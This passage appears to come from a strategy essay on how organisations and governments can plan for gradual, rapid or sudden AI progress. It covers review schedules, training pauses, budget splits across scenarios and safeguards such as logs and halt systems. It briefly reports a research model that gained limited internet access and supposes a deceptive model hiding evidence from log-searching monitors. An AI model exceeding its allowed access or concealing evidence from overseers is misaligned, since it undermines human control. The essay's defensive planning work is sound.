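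Even 30 days may become too long. In the worked example of the feedback loop, efficiency would rise by 28 percent during a one-month review that began in month 12, and would almost double during one that began in month 17. A company that expects such a curve should schedule tests by the amount of progress since the last test rather than by the calendar. Sarma and colleagues also expect yearly assessments to be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, and recommend tracking several indicators continuously, as financial traders do.

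If capabilities jump suddenly, when a model is tested relative to its first use matters more than the interval between tests. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Such a review could catch a jump that happened the day after a regular report, if the tests can detect the new ability.

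OpenAI has also shown that a leading company can stop work, at least briefly. In August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. It then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

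That system's speed helps under any of the three baselines, but the 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the order. If staff take two weeks to notice a problem, a faster switch will hardly help. The September pause also began with an incident that people could see. If a model became much more capable without misbehaving, there would be no such incident, so the company would need to decide in advance which test results should lead to a halt.

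### Whether to plan on superintelligence in 2027

Mowshowitz applies the same reasoning to a date when he says that a plan must work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027. He thinks dismissing a 2027 arrival is a clear mistake, although it isn't his baseline. Without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to an AI that could take over AI research by the end of 2028.

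He wants a plan to cover both cases mainly because small changes in how fast progress accelerates can move the date a long way. In the worked example of the feedback loop, each doubling takes 71 percent as long as the one before, and all the doublings together take about 20.5 months. At 80 percent, the total would be 30 months, and at 90 percent it would be 60. Nobody can measure this ratio precisely enough to rule out any of these totals.

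The AI Futures Project's forecasters have a strong reply, because they expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Lifland, whom Mowshowitz quotes, was very worried that people might lose control of their future within three to twelve months. He called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A reserve team can't deliver either. Leaders would have to make them their main task and start now. Planners who treat 2027 as one possibility among several may keep their ordinary schedules and add a small emergency fund.

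Mowshowitz's own view strengthens this reply. He has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody built it in 2027, and he concludes that people need more time. If he is right, a plan can handle a 2027 arrival only by delaying the technology, and organising a delay is most of what the forecasters want too.

The two sides are closer in practice than their labels suggest. Suppose an organisation has 100 units to spend, early spending helps only if superintelligence arrives in 2027, and later spending helps only if it doesn't. Suppose also that each extra unit does less good than the last, so that the benefit grows with the logarithm of the amount. The best plan then spends a share on 2027 equal to its probability:

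best amount to spend on 2027 = 100 × probability of 2027

Someone who puts the chance of a sudden jump at 45 percent should spend 45 percent of the budget on it, and someone who puts the chance at 60 percent should spend 60 percent. The rule doesn't change at 50 percent, where a possibility becomes the most likely case. Shlegeris, who according to Rodriguez sees about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year, should still spend a third of the budget on that possibility.

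On these assumptions, Mowshowitz is right that no organisation should commit all its resources to one year, and the forecasters are right that a small reserve would be far too little. An organisation that had used up all its money and credibility by December 2027 would have none left for 2028.

### Measures that serve under all three baselines

Sarma and colleagues argue that planning for the hardest scenarios often produces tools that also work in easier ones. This isn't true of every tool. A safety schedule that follows benchmark trends is little use in a jump, and a limit on very large training runs would miss a method as cheap as the one Byrnes expects. But several measures keep most of their value whichever view is right:

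| Measure | Gradual progress | Rapid but continuous progress | A jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong security for model weights | Reduces theft by rivals and criminals | Protects a lead that is growing quickly | Protects the new model from its first day |
| Tests before internal use | Find flaws while they are cheap to fix | Keep checks in step with each new model | Can catch the jump before the model starts work |
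| Complete logs of AI work inside companies | Help staff learn from small failures | Reveal how much of the research AI is doing | Record what the model did before anyone knew its abilities |
| A rehearsed way to halt training and use | Costs little to maintain | Gives reviewers time to catch up | Limits the harm once someone notices |
| Outside evaluators already in place | Correct a company's errors | Report without months of negotiation | Give governments someone independent to ask |

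All five have weaknesses. A deceptive model could try to hide evidence from an AI that searches the logs, and Anthropic recommends that companies treat evidence produced by such advanced systems as suspect. All five also depend on knowing which developers to watch. If a small, unknown team made the jump, the main protection would be society's ability to withstand it, for example by getting security fixes to users before attackers can exploit the flaws. The Defense Science Board's proposed office for fielding equipment quickly had a similar purpose.

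Planners can sort the remaining measures by how long they take. If protecting model weights properly takes 18 months and the warning is likely to come only six months before the protection is needed, work has to begin a year before the warning. A measure that takes three months can wait for the warning. Most work can wait for some kind of signal if progress is gradual, but in a jump only the measures already in place will help. The slowest preparations are therefore the most urgent, even for someone who thinks a jump is unlikely.

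Measures that can wait need a clear trigger. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider long timelines if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Claude's share of Anthropic's research work had reached about a quarter by August. That share isn't identical to the second trigger, but if it keeps growing at the same pace, it will reach half by about spring 2027.

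A government can also use different baselines for different policies. Sarma and colleagues think employment policy can respond to job losses and productivity changes as they appear, whereas safety and security measures should follow what AI systems can do. A labour ministry could reasonably plan around gradual change while the agency that protects model weights plans around rapid progress and keeps reserves for a jump.
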